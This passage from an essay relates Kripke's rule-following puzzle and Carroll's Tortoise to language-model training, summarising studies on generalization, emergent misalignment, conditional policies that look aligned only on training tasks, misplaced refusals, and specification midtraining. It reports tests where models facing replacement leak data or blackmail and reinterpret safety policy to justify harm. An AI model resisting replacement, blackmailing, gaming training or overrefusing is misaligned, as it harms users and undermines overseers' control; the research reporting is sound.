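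The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out Kripke's objections, one of which is that Ada's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she isn't disposed to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it agrees with plus for every number Ada could handle and gives 5 beyond that. A language model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so the same objection applies to it.

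The philosopher Simon Blackburn replies that ordinary dispositions also reach beyond what could happen. A glass is disposed to break if someone strikes it on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before it got there. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri with its nature unchanged, whereas Ada would need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. That brain would also let her beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, but this doesn't show that she has the potential to win the title. Boghossian's answer seems to apply to models too. Engineers can build a version that reads longer inputs, but what it does with longer numbers will depend on how they build it.

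The finitude objection probably matters little for a concept like "lie". The cases a developer cares about are short enough for a model to read, and the rival concepts that matter differ from the intended one on some of those cases. Kripke's objection from error is more troublesome. Suppose Smith never carries when he adds, so he answers 28 to 19 + 19. We would call this a mistake, but if he means whatever function matches his dispositions, he means addition without carrying, and 28 is the right answer. On this view, neither Smith's sums nor a model's use of "lie" could be systematically wrong.

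Jared Warren tries to save the dispositional reply by counting only what a speaker does in normal conditions, when she is sober, alert and free from interference. On his account, Ada means addition if, under those conditions, she reliably gives the sum and the proportion of other answers approaches zero as she answers more questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry objects that she might mean some other function and be making a mistake each time she gives the sum. To exclude this, Warren would apparently have to assume that she means addition, which is what he was trying to explain. A defender of the reply could deny that anyone could be wrong so consistently in normal conditions.

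Warren's idea is harder to apply to a model, because it is unclear what normal conditions are for one. The same weights can give different answers depending on the developer's instructions, the randomness in choosing tokens, and whether the model may reason in writing before answering. Testing it with the reasoning switched off might be like testing Ada after a sleepless night, or it might show what the model can really do. The choice of which conditions to treat as normal affects which answers count as errors.

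Kripke's last objection is that dispositions concern what Ada will say, while meaning concerns what she should say. If she means addition, she ought to answer 125 even if tiredness makes her answer 115. Many philosophers dispute that meaning creates such obligations. They can accept that "125" is correct and "115" incorrect without agreeing that Ada is obliged to give the correct answer.

### Simplicity and the learner's bias

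Perhaps Ada means plus rather than quus because plus is simpler. David Lewis defended a version of this idea. To "quadd", Ada would have to switch from what she had been doing to something else when the numbers got big. Nothing in her amounts to an intention to switch, so Lewis concluded that she intends addition. He thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others, as green is more natural than grue, and that our words refer to the most natural properties that fit our use of them.

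Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both colours and mathematical functions. Lewis's theory also seems to make it hard to explain how Ada knows what she means, because she can tell at once that 125 fits her use of "+" without working out which theory of her past answers is the most natural. Goodman showed that what looks simple depends on one's vocabulary. A thing is "bleen" if it is blue before t and green thereafter. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as grue before t and bleen thereafter, so in their language the definition of "green" would include a switch at t.

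Simplicity works better as an answer to the learning problem, because the learner only has to prefer the simpler rule, whether or not that preference tracks anything objective. Machine-learning researchers use "inductive bias" for whatever makes a learner generalize from its data in one way rather than another. A language model's bias comes partly from the network's design and partly from pretraining on text by people who talk about green and not about grue. So fine-tuning starts with a learner that probably favours human concepts. But the dictionary's concept of lying and the developer's are both human, so a preference for human concepts doesn't decide between them.

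An experiment on addition shows how much bias can matter. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on sums of numbers with up to twenty digits and then tested it on longer numbers. In one version, they also gave the network numerical features, such as a signal for a number's size. In another, they told it which column each digit belonged to, but nothing about how to carry. The percentages of exactly correct answers were:

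| Training | Up to 20 digits | 21–22 digits | 23–24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With numerical features | 98.50 | 73.40 | 10.35 |
| With column positions | 91.80 | 72.85 | 34.20 |

All three versions learned from sums of the same lengths, but they extended what they learned very differently. Better internal information about numbers didn't guarantee success. In Llama-3.2-1B, another small model, a simple classifier could read the last digit of the sum from the network's internal state in 12.7% of cases after ordinary fine-tuning and 84.8% after training with numerical features, but the model still failed on longer numbers.

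Barman and colleagues conclude that a bias extends the range over which a model applies a rule without fixing how the rule continues beyond it. They are right if the challenge is that of Kripke's sceptic, who can always define quus so that it diverges from addition only at larger numbers. But their findings about learning are more encouraging than they suggest. A hint about columns raised accuracy on the longest sums from zero to about a third, and nobody has shown that a better hint couldn't raise it much further.

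Barman and colleagues also consider learning in the limit, a formal theory of learning. In one example, a learner guesses that every number in an endless sequence is positive and abandons the guess at the first negative one, so it needs at most one change of mind to reach the right answer. They object that this assumes "positive" keeps the same meaning as the sequence grows, which the sceptic denies. The result might be of limited use even to someone who ignores the sceptic, because a learner that has seen a million positive numbers still can't tell whether the next one will be negative.

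### Correction by other people

Kripke's solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is to stop looking for a fact about Ada alone. Other people are entitled to say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough, particularly in simple cases, and if her wrong answers aren't as bizarre as 5. Saying so admits her to the community of people who add. This is useful when we want to know, for instance, whether a grocer counts as we do.

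The sceptic can raise the same doubt about the community, whose members have also done only finitely many sums and said "she means addition" only finitely many times. If nothing settles the correct use of "+", it is unclear what could settle the correct use of "she means addition".

Even so, communal correction offers something that a fixed test lacks. A person who misuses "lie" will sooner or later meet someone who objects, even in situations nobody foresaw. Barman and colleagues point out that a model is tested only against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of people's judgments about particular cases. They add that a community's corrections settle which answer counts as right without explaining which ability produces it. A developer can extend the record by collecting disputed cases after release, asking people to judge them, and training the next version on the results. Each round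 is finite, but it can concentrate on the cases where the plausible rivals disagree.

### Conforming to a rule and following it

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, argues that language models conform to the rules of inference without following them, roughly as a planet conforms to the law of gravity but can't treat a departure from it as a mistake. In his view, meaning depends on practices in which people hold each other to commitments. Children enter these practices when adults correct them, since to correct a child is to treat her as answerable for what she said. He thinks training a model, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from people's ratings, only adjusts which tokens are likely to follow which, so the trained model still doesn't respond to inferential norms as norms.

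Sambrotta grants that chatbots give reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims. He calls these simulations of assertion, because no one undertakes the commitments an assertion normally involves. It follows that no amount of good behaviour could show that a model follows a rule.

Part of this argument relies on describing training as statistical, but that description may be accurate without excluding others. A neuroscientist could describe a child's learning as the strengthening of connections between cells, and this wouldn't show that the child responds only to the norms of cell biology. Sellars's child also conforms to rules before she follows any, so we need to know what she later acquires that a model lacks.

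A person can't always follow a rule by consulting it and working out what it requires. Working that out is itself an inference, and inferring is a case of following a rule, so she would need a further rule for that, and so on without end. Sambrotta also rejects this account of rule-following. Alexander Miller suggests that someone trained in a practice applies its rules directly, with no step in between. If so, a model that simply draws the right conclusion doesn't fall short of a person for that reason. But Miller's notion of training already involves meaning and understanding, and Sambrotta would deny that a model gets training of that kind.

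The remaining issue is answerability. In Brandom's theory, people are committed partly because others keep score on them, so one might ask why users couldn't keep score on a chatbot. Sambrotta replies that the chatbot can't bear the responsibility, and that it usually speaks for no identifiable person or firm. The second point is less convincing when a company uses a chatbot to answer customers on its own website.

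The charge seems stronger about responsibility than about inference. Developers who want a model to stop calling honest mistakes lies can settle for conformity that extends to new cases, though they may still want something closer to rule-following. Suppose a model calls a mistaken weather forecast a lie, and a user points to the clause on lying in its specification. A model that can correct itself would withdraw the label and stop applying it to similar forecasts later in the conversation. This is a useful difference between two models that make the same initial mistake, even if Sambrotta would call it a better simulation.

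### When a model has the formula but gets the answer wrong

Barman and colleagues tested whether models that can state the right rule also give answers that fit it. They tested ten open models, whose weights anyone can download, on 214 school word problems, each with a partner that has the same structure but a different story and different numbers. In one problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In its partner, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, uses 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each.

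The researchers asked each model for three things:

1. To solve the partner problem directly. The answer is $3,485.
2. To write a formula for the original problem, with letters in place of the quantities. Here it is (a − b − c)d.
3. To solve the partner problem by applying the formula it had just written.

Two Alibaba models did almost equally well on the direct task. Qwen3-32B solved 91.6% of the problems, and the smaller Qwen3-8B solved 90.2%. But the larger model got the right answer with its own formula in 86.9% of cases, and the smaller one in 72.0%. Most of this difference would not have shown up in a test of direct answers.

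The researchers then raised the largest quantity in each problem to thirteen digits. Qwen3-32B's success with its own formula fell to 43.5% and Qwen3-8B's to 30.4%. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model from Meta, fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although more than 85% of its formulas were still correct. Wrong formulas can't explain most of these failures. Qwen3-32B had written a correct formula for 191 problems. It solved 181 of these with the original quantities and 90 with the large ones. Writing the formula didn't help it much, since it solved 45.3% of the problems when the researchers gave it the large quantities with their labels but without the formula.

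In another test, the prompt gave a rule for adding two numbers. The model had to add the last digits and any carry, write the new digit in front of the result so far, delete the last digits, and repeat until no digits were left, recording each step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right but recorded the steps correctly for only 24 of those 90. An appendix to the paper reports no correct executions even under looser scoring, which is hard to reconcile with the 24. On either count, most of the correct sums came from something other than the written steps.

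A model can give the right answer even when its recorded working is wrong. Qwen3-32B almost always deleted the right digits, but its recorded carry was correct in only 49.4% of steps, about as often as if it had written the same carry every time. When asked to add 55,900 and 40,560, it wrote a zero in front of the result at each step and finished with a record that would give 100,000, but then answered 96,460, which is correct. There was a similar mismatch in a test of geometrical rules. OLMo-2-32B, another open model, gave the right yes-or-no answer in 57.4% of cases, but supported it with a sound derivation in only 17.6%.

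These results show that a correct answer is poor evidence that one of these models used the rule in its prompt, and that a correct formula is poor evidence that it can apply the formula to large numbers. The models worked without calculators or other tools, and the Qwen models' thinking mode, which lets them reason at length before answering, was switched off. The researchers also limited how much the models could write and, in the word problems, did not accept rounded answers. The experiments therefore don't show the limits of frontier models, or even of the same Qwen models with a calculator. Barman and colleagues say the results don't establish failure under every computational regime.

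### Do the mistakes reveal a different rule?

Kripke's argument about plus and quus does not predict the collapse on long numbers, although Barman and colleagues say it does. The argument applies just as much to someone who never gets a sum wrong, since her answers so far also fit some version of quus. Whether a model's failures show that it learned a different rule is a separate question that depends on what the failures are like.

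A mistake is evidence for a rival rule if the rival predicts it. If Smith answers 28 to 19 + 19, he may have slipped. If he also answers 32 to 27 + 15, and sees nothing wrong with his answers when someone shows him how to carry, addition without carrying explains them better than carelessness does. Whatever produced Qwen3-32B's answer to 55,900 + 40,560 took the carry into account, even though the model's written record put a carry of 0 where there should have been a 1. The model answered 96,460, whereas addition without carrying, which would explain the 0, gives 95,460.

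The effect of length is also evidence about whether a model's errors are ordinary slips. If every column had the same independent chance of going wrong, a model that got 90% of five-digit sums right would get about 48% of thirty-five-digit sums right. Qwen3-32B got 39% with the rule in its prompt, so ordinary slips could explain most of its decline. They can't explain why Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to zero, since the same calculation predicts about 25%. They also can't explain why Qwen3-0.6B, after ordinary fine-tuning, correctly answered 76% of sums with up to twenty digits and none that were just longer.

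A sudden failure at the edge of the training data suggests that the model learned something that depended on the lengths it had seen. It might have learned either a rival rule or how to add but not how to keep track of a twenty-first digit. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate these explanations. The scores also count only exact matches, so they don't show whether the wrong answers follow a pattern.

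The same approach works for "lie". If a model calls three in a hundred honest mistakes lies, and the three have nothing in common, it has probably just misapplied the concept. If it calls every mistaken forecast a lie but never does so with mistaken testimony, it is more likely using a concept that treats forecasts differently.

### Narrow data and broad traits

A model can also extend its training too far. If someone fine-tunes a model on harmful answers to medical questions, the data fit "give harmful medical answers" and "give harmful answers" equally well. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases in which the model follows the broader instruction, so that narrow fine-tuning leads to bad behaviour on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues tested for it with neutral, open-ended questions.

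The learner's bias seems to affect how far the trait spreads. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the resulting misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict the unevenness from a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the training data equally well but left the model better behaved elsewhere, and didn't find a convincing one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes in its title that the fine-tuning draws on patterns of activity for a kind of character that the model could already represent. If so, the narrow data only need to bring out the broad trait, rather than teach it.

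*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both in families with more than 200 billion weights. Severity correlated with model size at 0.67. The models learned the narrow task before the misalignment appeared, and stopping early usually avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the performance on the task. So the same data can produce a narrow trait after some training and a broad one after more. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that in one model in a replication, stopping early only suppressed the broad trait's expression, so it may not always remove the trait.

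*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning induced misalignment, but that the result depended heavily on seemingly minor features of the data. At first, a few well-behaved examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately. After the experimenters normalised the data while preserving its meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Some apparent changes of character may therefore be responses to surface features of the data.

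One way to check whether the questions themselves cause the misbehavior is to train a second model on the same questions with good answers. If only the model trained on bad answers misbehaves, the topic and format of the questions can't be the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) makes this comparison for twelve of its thirteen datasets, using eight open models. But it trains each model only once on each dataset, so it can't show how much the outcome varies between runs, and the replication with twelve models suggests that this variation matters.

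Harmless data can have broad effects too, which researchers call weird generalization. This can happen without any change to the weights. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a prompt containing innocuous biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, written as questions and answers. After five to ten facts, the model began to identify itself as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53. With about six facts, it claimed to be Hitler half the time. No single fact required the model to answer as Hitler, but together the facts fitted the hypothesis that he was giving the answers.

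The effect also appeared in two other open models and with other characters, such as the Terminator. But it did not appear with three datasets from the original work on weird generalization (German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names), so prompting doesn't reproduce everything that fine-tuning does.

The same researchers also fine-tuned models on persona data that carried a tag. According to *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, the rate at which the model claimed the persona's identity fell from 60% to zero when evidence against the persona carried the same tag, but rose to 72% when that evidence had no tag. The models had apparently learned one rule for tagged text and another for untagged text, much as quus has one rule for some cases and another for the rest. A preference for simple rules therefore doesn't stop a model from learning a conditional one when the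 data encourage it.

Conditional rules of this kind could make training look more successful than it is. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes a model as a mixture of policies, each used in certain conditions. Further training may then change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies themselves. If the model picks up cues that distinguish the training tasks from ordinary use, it can improve on every training task without improving elsewhere. A developer who sees only the training tasks can't detect this, because they are like the sums for which plus and quus give the same answer.

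Released models also use trained behaviours in the wrong places. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes an automated search for prompts that set off behaviours such as refusing or writing code where they don't belong. When the search targeted misplaced refusals, all of its results for GPT-5.1 were genuine failures, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. When it targeted misplaced code, the figures were 0% for GPT-5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 4.5. Because these percentages come from a deliberate search, we can infer little from them about how often ordinary users meet such failures. But the failures usually persisted when the wording changed slightly, which suggests that the models had learned to respond to something more general than the exact words of a prompt.

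## Stating a rule in a specification and getting a model to act on it

In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts every rule he hears and still won't draw the conclusion. Developers of language models face a similar problem when a model recites its specification's clause on lying but still calls honest mistakes lies.

### The Tortoise's regress

Achilles begins with two premises and a conclusion adapted from Euclid:

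- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: These two sides of the triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: These two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept it. The argument then goes like this:

1. Achilles asks him to accept C: "If A and B are true, Z is true." The Tortoise accepts C once Achilles has written it down, but still doesn't accept Z.
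2. Achilles says that Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise wants that in writing too, so Achilles adds D: "If A, B and C are true, Z is true." The Tortoise accepts D, but not Z.
3. Achilles adds E: "If A, B, C and D are true, Z is true." The Tortoise can accept this as well, and ask for another.

When the narrator comes back some months later, they have reached step one thousand and one, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

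Each new premise is true, and the Tortoise is right to accept it. But it only lengthens his list of premises, and he can still ask what takes him from that list to Z. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in an introduction that shares the dialogue's title, write that it drew no replies in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now consider it a classic. Carroll doesn't explain the moral, but it is usually taken to be that a rule of inference can't function as one more premise. C only helps someone who is already disposed to infer q from p and "if p then q". Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* quotes the philosopher Peter Winch, who thought that learning to infer is partly "learning to do something".

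The same thing can happen with "lie". Suppose a reader accepts "whoever lies believes that what they say is false" and "Dana lied that the shop was shut", but doesn't conclude that Dana believed the shop was open. We could add the clause "If someone lied, conclude that they believed otherwise." But a reader who has trouble applying the first rule to Dana will have the same trouble applying the new clause.

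Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a related difficulty in his *Philosophical Investigations*. Walkers follow a signpost in the direction of its finger, but nothing on the post stops someone from going the opposite way. If we pin up a note that explains how to read signposts, the walker can misread the note. Kripke's sceptic reinterpreted Ada's word "carry" in the same way. The walker's problem differs slightly from the Tortoise's, because the Tortoise understands each sentence but doesn't act on it, while the walker acts on a reading that nobody intended. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation and that shows in what people do from case to case.

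### Knowing a rule and being disposed to act on it

Here, someone knows a rule if she can state it, explain it and answer questions about it. She is disposed to act on it if she does what it requires when a case comes up, even when nobody has mentioned the rule. People often have the disposition without the knowledge. Most English speakers, for example, use "lie" correctly but can't state the rule they follow. The models that Barman and colleagues tested wrote correct formulas and then got the sums wrong, which is more like having the knowledge without the disposition. Carroll's regress suggests that getting someone to accept more statements about a rule won't always give her the disposition to act on it.

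The analogy between the Tortoise and a language model is weak in places, though. Achilles can only write in his notebook. A document in a model's prompt is somewhat like an entry in that notebook, but training on a document changes the weights, and so changes the reader. Carroll's dialogue doesn't rule out that training on sentence C makes a model go from A and B to Z. We have to run the experiment to find out whether it does.

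The Tortoise also wants to know what logically compels him to accept Z, whereas a developer only needs something that reliably causes the model to draw the right conclusion. A pretrained model already draws many ordinary inferences, so it is more like a competent reader who has just received new office rules than someone who can't reason from "if p then q". The open question is whether it will connect the new rules with the abilities it already has.

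### How developers use specifications

Of the two best-known specifications, OpenAI's Model Spec leans more towards clear rules, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company rewrote in January 2026, explains values and tries to cultivate judgment that the model can apply to new situations. Developers mostly use specifications to produce training data, although either kind of document could also go into the model's prompt.

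The oldest of the methods in use is constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, set out its steps:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts that invite harmful replies.
2. A copy of the model criticises each answer in light of one principle, picked at random from the constitution.
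3. The first model revises its answer. The criticism and revision repeat several times, with a new principle each time.
4. The developer trains a new model on the revised answers.
5. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a judge model chooses the one that better fits a randomly picked principle. These choices then guide reinforcement learning.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024, brings the specification into the model's written reasoning. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes a version of it in its pipeline. The model gpt-oss-20b answers questions with a constitution in its instructions, and a prompt asks it to consider the constitution as it reasons. Training then uses only the examples in which both the reasoning and the answer fit the constitution, with the instructions removed. In a later stage of reinforcement learning, a judge model checks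 new answers against the constitution, but the reasoning is unsupervised.

The constitutional distillation in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) works without written demonstrations. The teacher and student share the same weights, but the teacher has the constitution in its prompt, while the student has no constitution and a small set of extra trainable weights. The student writes an answer, the teacher scores it, and training moves the student towards what the teacher would have written.

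All of these methods train a model to do without the text what another model, or an earlier version of itself, did when given the text. In distillation, the teacher consults the rules first, like Sellars's Smith, while the student might go straight to the conclusion, like his Jones. Deliberative alignment also trains the model on the reasoning, so it is more likely to produce a Smith who has memorized the rules. Some developers would prefer that because people can check whether the reasoning cites the right clause.

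### Documents first, then demonstrations

Demonstrations show how the assistant behaves but not why. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model the reasons before fine-tuning it on demonstrations. They generated varied documents discussing a specification and trained the model on them as if they were more pretraining text. This stage is called "midtraining" because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. Other researchers use similar synthetic documents to implant beliefs about particular facts, but these documents describe how the model should behave and why.

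In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues used chat transcripts in which the assistant stated cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences fit a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all. Li and colleagues wrote one specification that explained them by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same transcripts.

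The two models generalized differently. The one trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper items in areas that the transcripts never mentioned, such as art, transport and fashion. The one trained on documents about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese transcripts showed the values less strongly, so the transcripts also contributed to the effect.

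This is evidence that documents can single out one of several rules that fit the same demonstrations, which is the problem that plus and quus illustrate, but it isn't evidence that they can install a new concept. Llama had presumably learned about both affordability and America in pretraining, and only needed to learn which of them explained the demonstrations about cheese. A developer who wants a model to use the ordinary concept of lying rather than the dictionary's is in a similar position, because both concepts already appear in the training text.

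Li and colleagues then tried something closer to practical use. In their tests of agentic misalignment, the model manages a company's email and discovers that the company may replace it. It has an opportunity to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. The specification for this experiment explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't trust arguments that the ends justify the means. It also borrows Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The demonstrations were short conversations with a single question and answer, so nothing in them looked much like the test. The average rates of harmful behaviour were:

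| Model | Starting rate | Demonstrations with written reasoning | Documents, then demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The middle column is Li and colleagues' baseline for deliberative alignment, which includes only the fine-tuning stage and not the reinforcement learning. Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone came close to the combined result. The combination also beat the baseline on both models when the demonstrations contained no reasoning. That may be useful to developers who read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour and don't want to train that reasoning to look good.

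The documents' advantage may not last as the number of demonstrations grows. Li and colleagues varied that number from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations to do equally well. Qwen3-32B needed about a sixtieth as many when the demonstrations contained no reasoning and a tenth as many when they did. But with the largest sets of demonstrations that contained reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. Harmful behaviour was close to zero either way, so the test was too easy to show whether any difference remained. Each result also comes from a single training run.

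The cheese and email experiments started from different kinds of model, though the results don't make this obvious. In the comments on *Model spec midtraining*, the LessWrong version of the post, one of the researchers explains that they normally give the documents to a base model, which hasn't yet been trained as a chatbot. For the email tests, they used finished chatbots because they wanted to know whether the method helps with models already in use. A commenter had worried that a model that already has an identity might take the documents as a description of what its trainers want to see and merely play along. The email tests can't distinguish such a model from one that has adopted the values, unless a model that is playing along stops when threatened with replacement.

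### Reasons, subrules and motivated readings

Li and colleagues also used the method to compare three ways of writing a specification based on the same five rules. The first version stated only the rules, the second added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third split the rules into many subrules and was as long as the second. They generated the same amount of training data from each version.

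Both longer versions led to less misaligned behaviour than the bare rules. The most interesting difference was in what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify a harmful action:

| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

These models behaved a bit like Wittgenstein's walker, except that their misreadings were convenient. Adding reasons to the rules gave the models more text that they could misread, but they reinterpreted the reasons less often than they had reinterpreted the bare rules.

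A possible explanation is that stating the reason for a rule excludes many misreadings at once. Suppose the rule is "protect confidential data", and a model decides that the best way to protect the data is to blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. A subrule against blackmail would exclude that reading but leave many others open. Explaining that the rule exists so that people can trust the model would make all of them look wrong. However, Li and colleagues tested only five rules and two models from one family, and their comparison provides little evidence about rules whose reasons are disputed, as the reasons for "do not lie" may be.

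### Models that recall a rule without following it

Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team adapted the method for Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. They began with a short list of desirable traits and generated forum threads, blog posts, emails and research papers about a world in which Gemini has those traits. They also gave a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, instructions that included the relevant trait, had it write demonstrations, and removed the instructions before training.

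The demonstrations improved behaviour on all four of the team's safety tests, though by varying amounts. The tests included the email scenario and a role-play in which the model is a therapist and a delusional client tries to get it to confirm the delusion. The documents helped on most of the tests and often added to the effect of the demonstrations.

The team also tested whether the models knew the traits by asking abstract questions such as "What are three important values?" The documents taught this knowledge much better than demonstrations alone did. But early models trained on the documents recalled the traits better without reliably showing them in conversation, and the team got good results on the knowledge test before it got any on behaviour. So a developer who tests a model only by asking about its specification might wrongly conclude that training has worked.

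Training on demonstrations also led the model to overapply a behavior. To teach "appropriate agency", the team trained the model on conversations in which it asked users to clarify vague requests. Every example was sensible, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Similarly, a model trained only on conversations in which it correctly spots a lie could learn to see lies where there are none. The document that worked best in the DeepMind experiments also explained when not to act on a trait and how to weigh traits against each other, though the team didn't test whether those explanations were why it worked best.

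A larger set of experiments makes the gap between recalling and acting easier to see. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One collection of documents describes clerks who follow a charter, which has rules about which crews qualify and who goes first but never mentions cost. Another describes clerks who maximise profit. The experimenters could set the prices so that both policies led to the same crew or to different ones.

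When the demonstrations fitted both policies, the documents determined the model's behaviour, as they had with the cheese. GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, was trained on 190 million tokens of documents. It followed the charter 90% of the time if the documents were about the charter, and maximised profit 92% of the time if they were about profit. The experimenters then replaced 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations, or 2%, with examples that favoured the other policy. The model trained on charter documents now followed the charter in only 13% of cases. The effect was smaller for the model trained on profit documents, which still chose the profitable crew in 46%.

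In ordinary chat, the charter model's responses still included the rules and a stated preference for them over profit about as often as before. But its choices became more sensitive to price, and it followed the charter less as doing so became more expensive. This suggests that the few conflicting examples changed how much the model's choices depended on what it had learned about the charter, without erasing what it had learned.

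In another version, Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a Gemma model that reasons before it answers. The charter model often used charter concepts to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had encountered only in the documents, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. This recalls the Tortoise, although the experimenters couldn't tell whether the model was ignoring some of the rules or had failed to remember them.

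The experimenters also tested rules that appeared in the documents but not in the demonstrations, which covered five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses in 53% of cases, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%. Some of that gain came from stories in the documents about clerks applying the two clauses. When the experimenters replaced these stories with general descriptions of clerks who followed the clauses, the gain shrank in both models.

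The result was worse in a second setting, a made-up programming language called Python 4, which has a third truth value, "Perhaps", and ends every line with two semicolons. Fine-tuning on programs that used four of its unusual rules made models better at those four, but worse at four others that they had only read about. Fine-tuning a model to write one part of Python 4 may improve only its writing of that part.

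These results look much less encouraging than Li and colleagues', where short conversations led to good behaviour in an unfamiliar email scenario. Part of the explanation may be how closely the rules are related. The charter settles ties by comparing crews' recent work, then their deferrals, then their rank in a registry, and nobody could work out one of these clauses from the others. A model that has learned reasons for accepting its own replacement can apply them to both blackmail and leaking data. If this explanation is right, the inferences that belong to "lie" should transfer fairly well, because "she believed it was false" is connected with almost everything else that people write about lying. An unusual stipulation, such as Grotius's exception for robbers, would probably need its own demonstrations, though nobody has compared the two cases.

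Baines and colleagues mostly ran each condition once, in invented settings, and they expect large developers to have better methods than the published ones. OpenAI's early attempt at something similar, described in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, also gave weak results. OpenAI trained two copies of a model about the size of its o4-mini, one on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs behave well and the other on documents in which they behave badly. After training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, the two copies differed on questions that resembled the documents, but not consistently on realistic chats or tasks. The documents were stories about AIs rather than explanations of a specification, so the experiment doesn't directly test Li and colleagues' method.

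### When the clause leaves the case open

Getting a model to act on a rule is harder when the rule itself is unclear, as it often is. Suppose a specification says "do not lie", and a company tells its chatbot to keep its instructions confidential. The chatbot accidentally quotes a paragraph of them to a user, who writes, "You've just shown me your instructions. For the record, do you have any?" If the chatbot answers "No", it is unclear whether it has lied in the sense the rule intends.

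The user knows the answer is false, and the chatbot has every reason to expect that she knows. The denial is bald-faced, like the student's to the dean, so it is a lie on Sorensen's definition but not on the traditional one. A model that followed "do not lie" perfectly could therefore give either answer, depending on which concept of lying it had.

The developer could add "even if nobody is deceived". This settles the chatbot's denial but raises the question of how the model should respond when a user asks it to play a guilty suspect who denies everything. Another clause could exempt role-play, but someone would then have to say when role-play begins and ends. Unlike the Tortoise's premises, each of these clauses settles cases that were open before, though they don't settle every case.

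This kind of ambiguity affects training because, in constitutional AI and in reinforcement learning with a judge model, the judge's reading of the clause determines which answers get rewarded. If the judge sometimes treats bald-faced denials as lies and sometimes doesn't, the rewards are inconsistent. If it consistently treats them one way, the model learns to do the same, even if the developer never considered the question.

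In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems in OpenAI's Model Spec. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to trade off two values, such as doing what the user asks and giving sound business advice. They collected answers from twelve models and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. They then had three models judge whether the answers from five OpenAI models complied with the spec.

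The majority of judges found a problem with all five answers for 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, and for 5.1% of requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. A wide range of answers should make it more likely that at least one complies, so Zhang and colleagues infer that the spec itself is often at fault. They found requests for information with both legitimate and dangerous uses, where helping conflicts with the safety rules and refusing conflicts with the instruction to assume good intentions. No answer to such a request could satisfy both. Some of the failures may have other causes, though, such as all five models having learned the same mistake.

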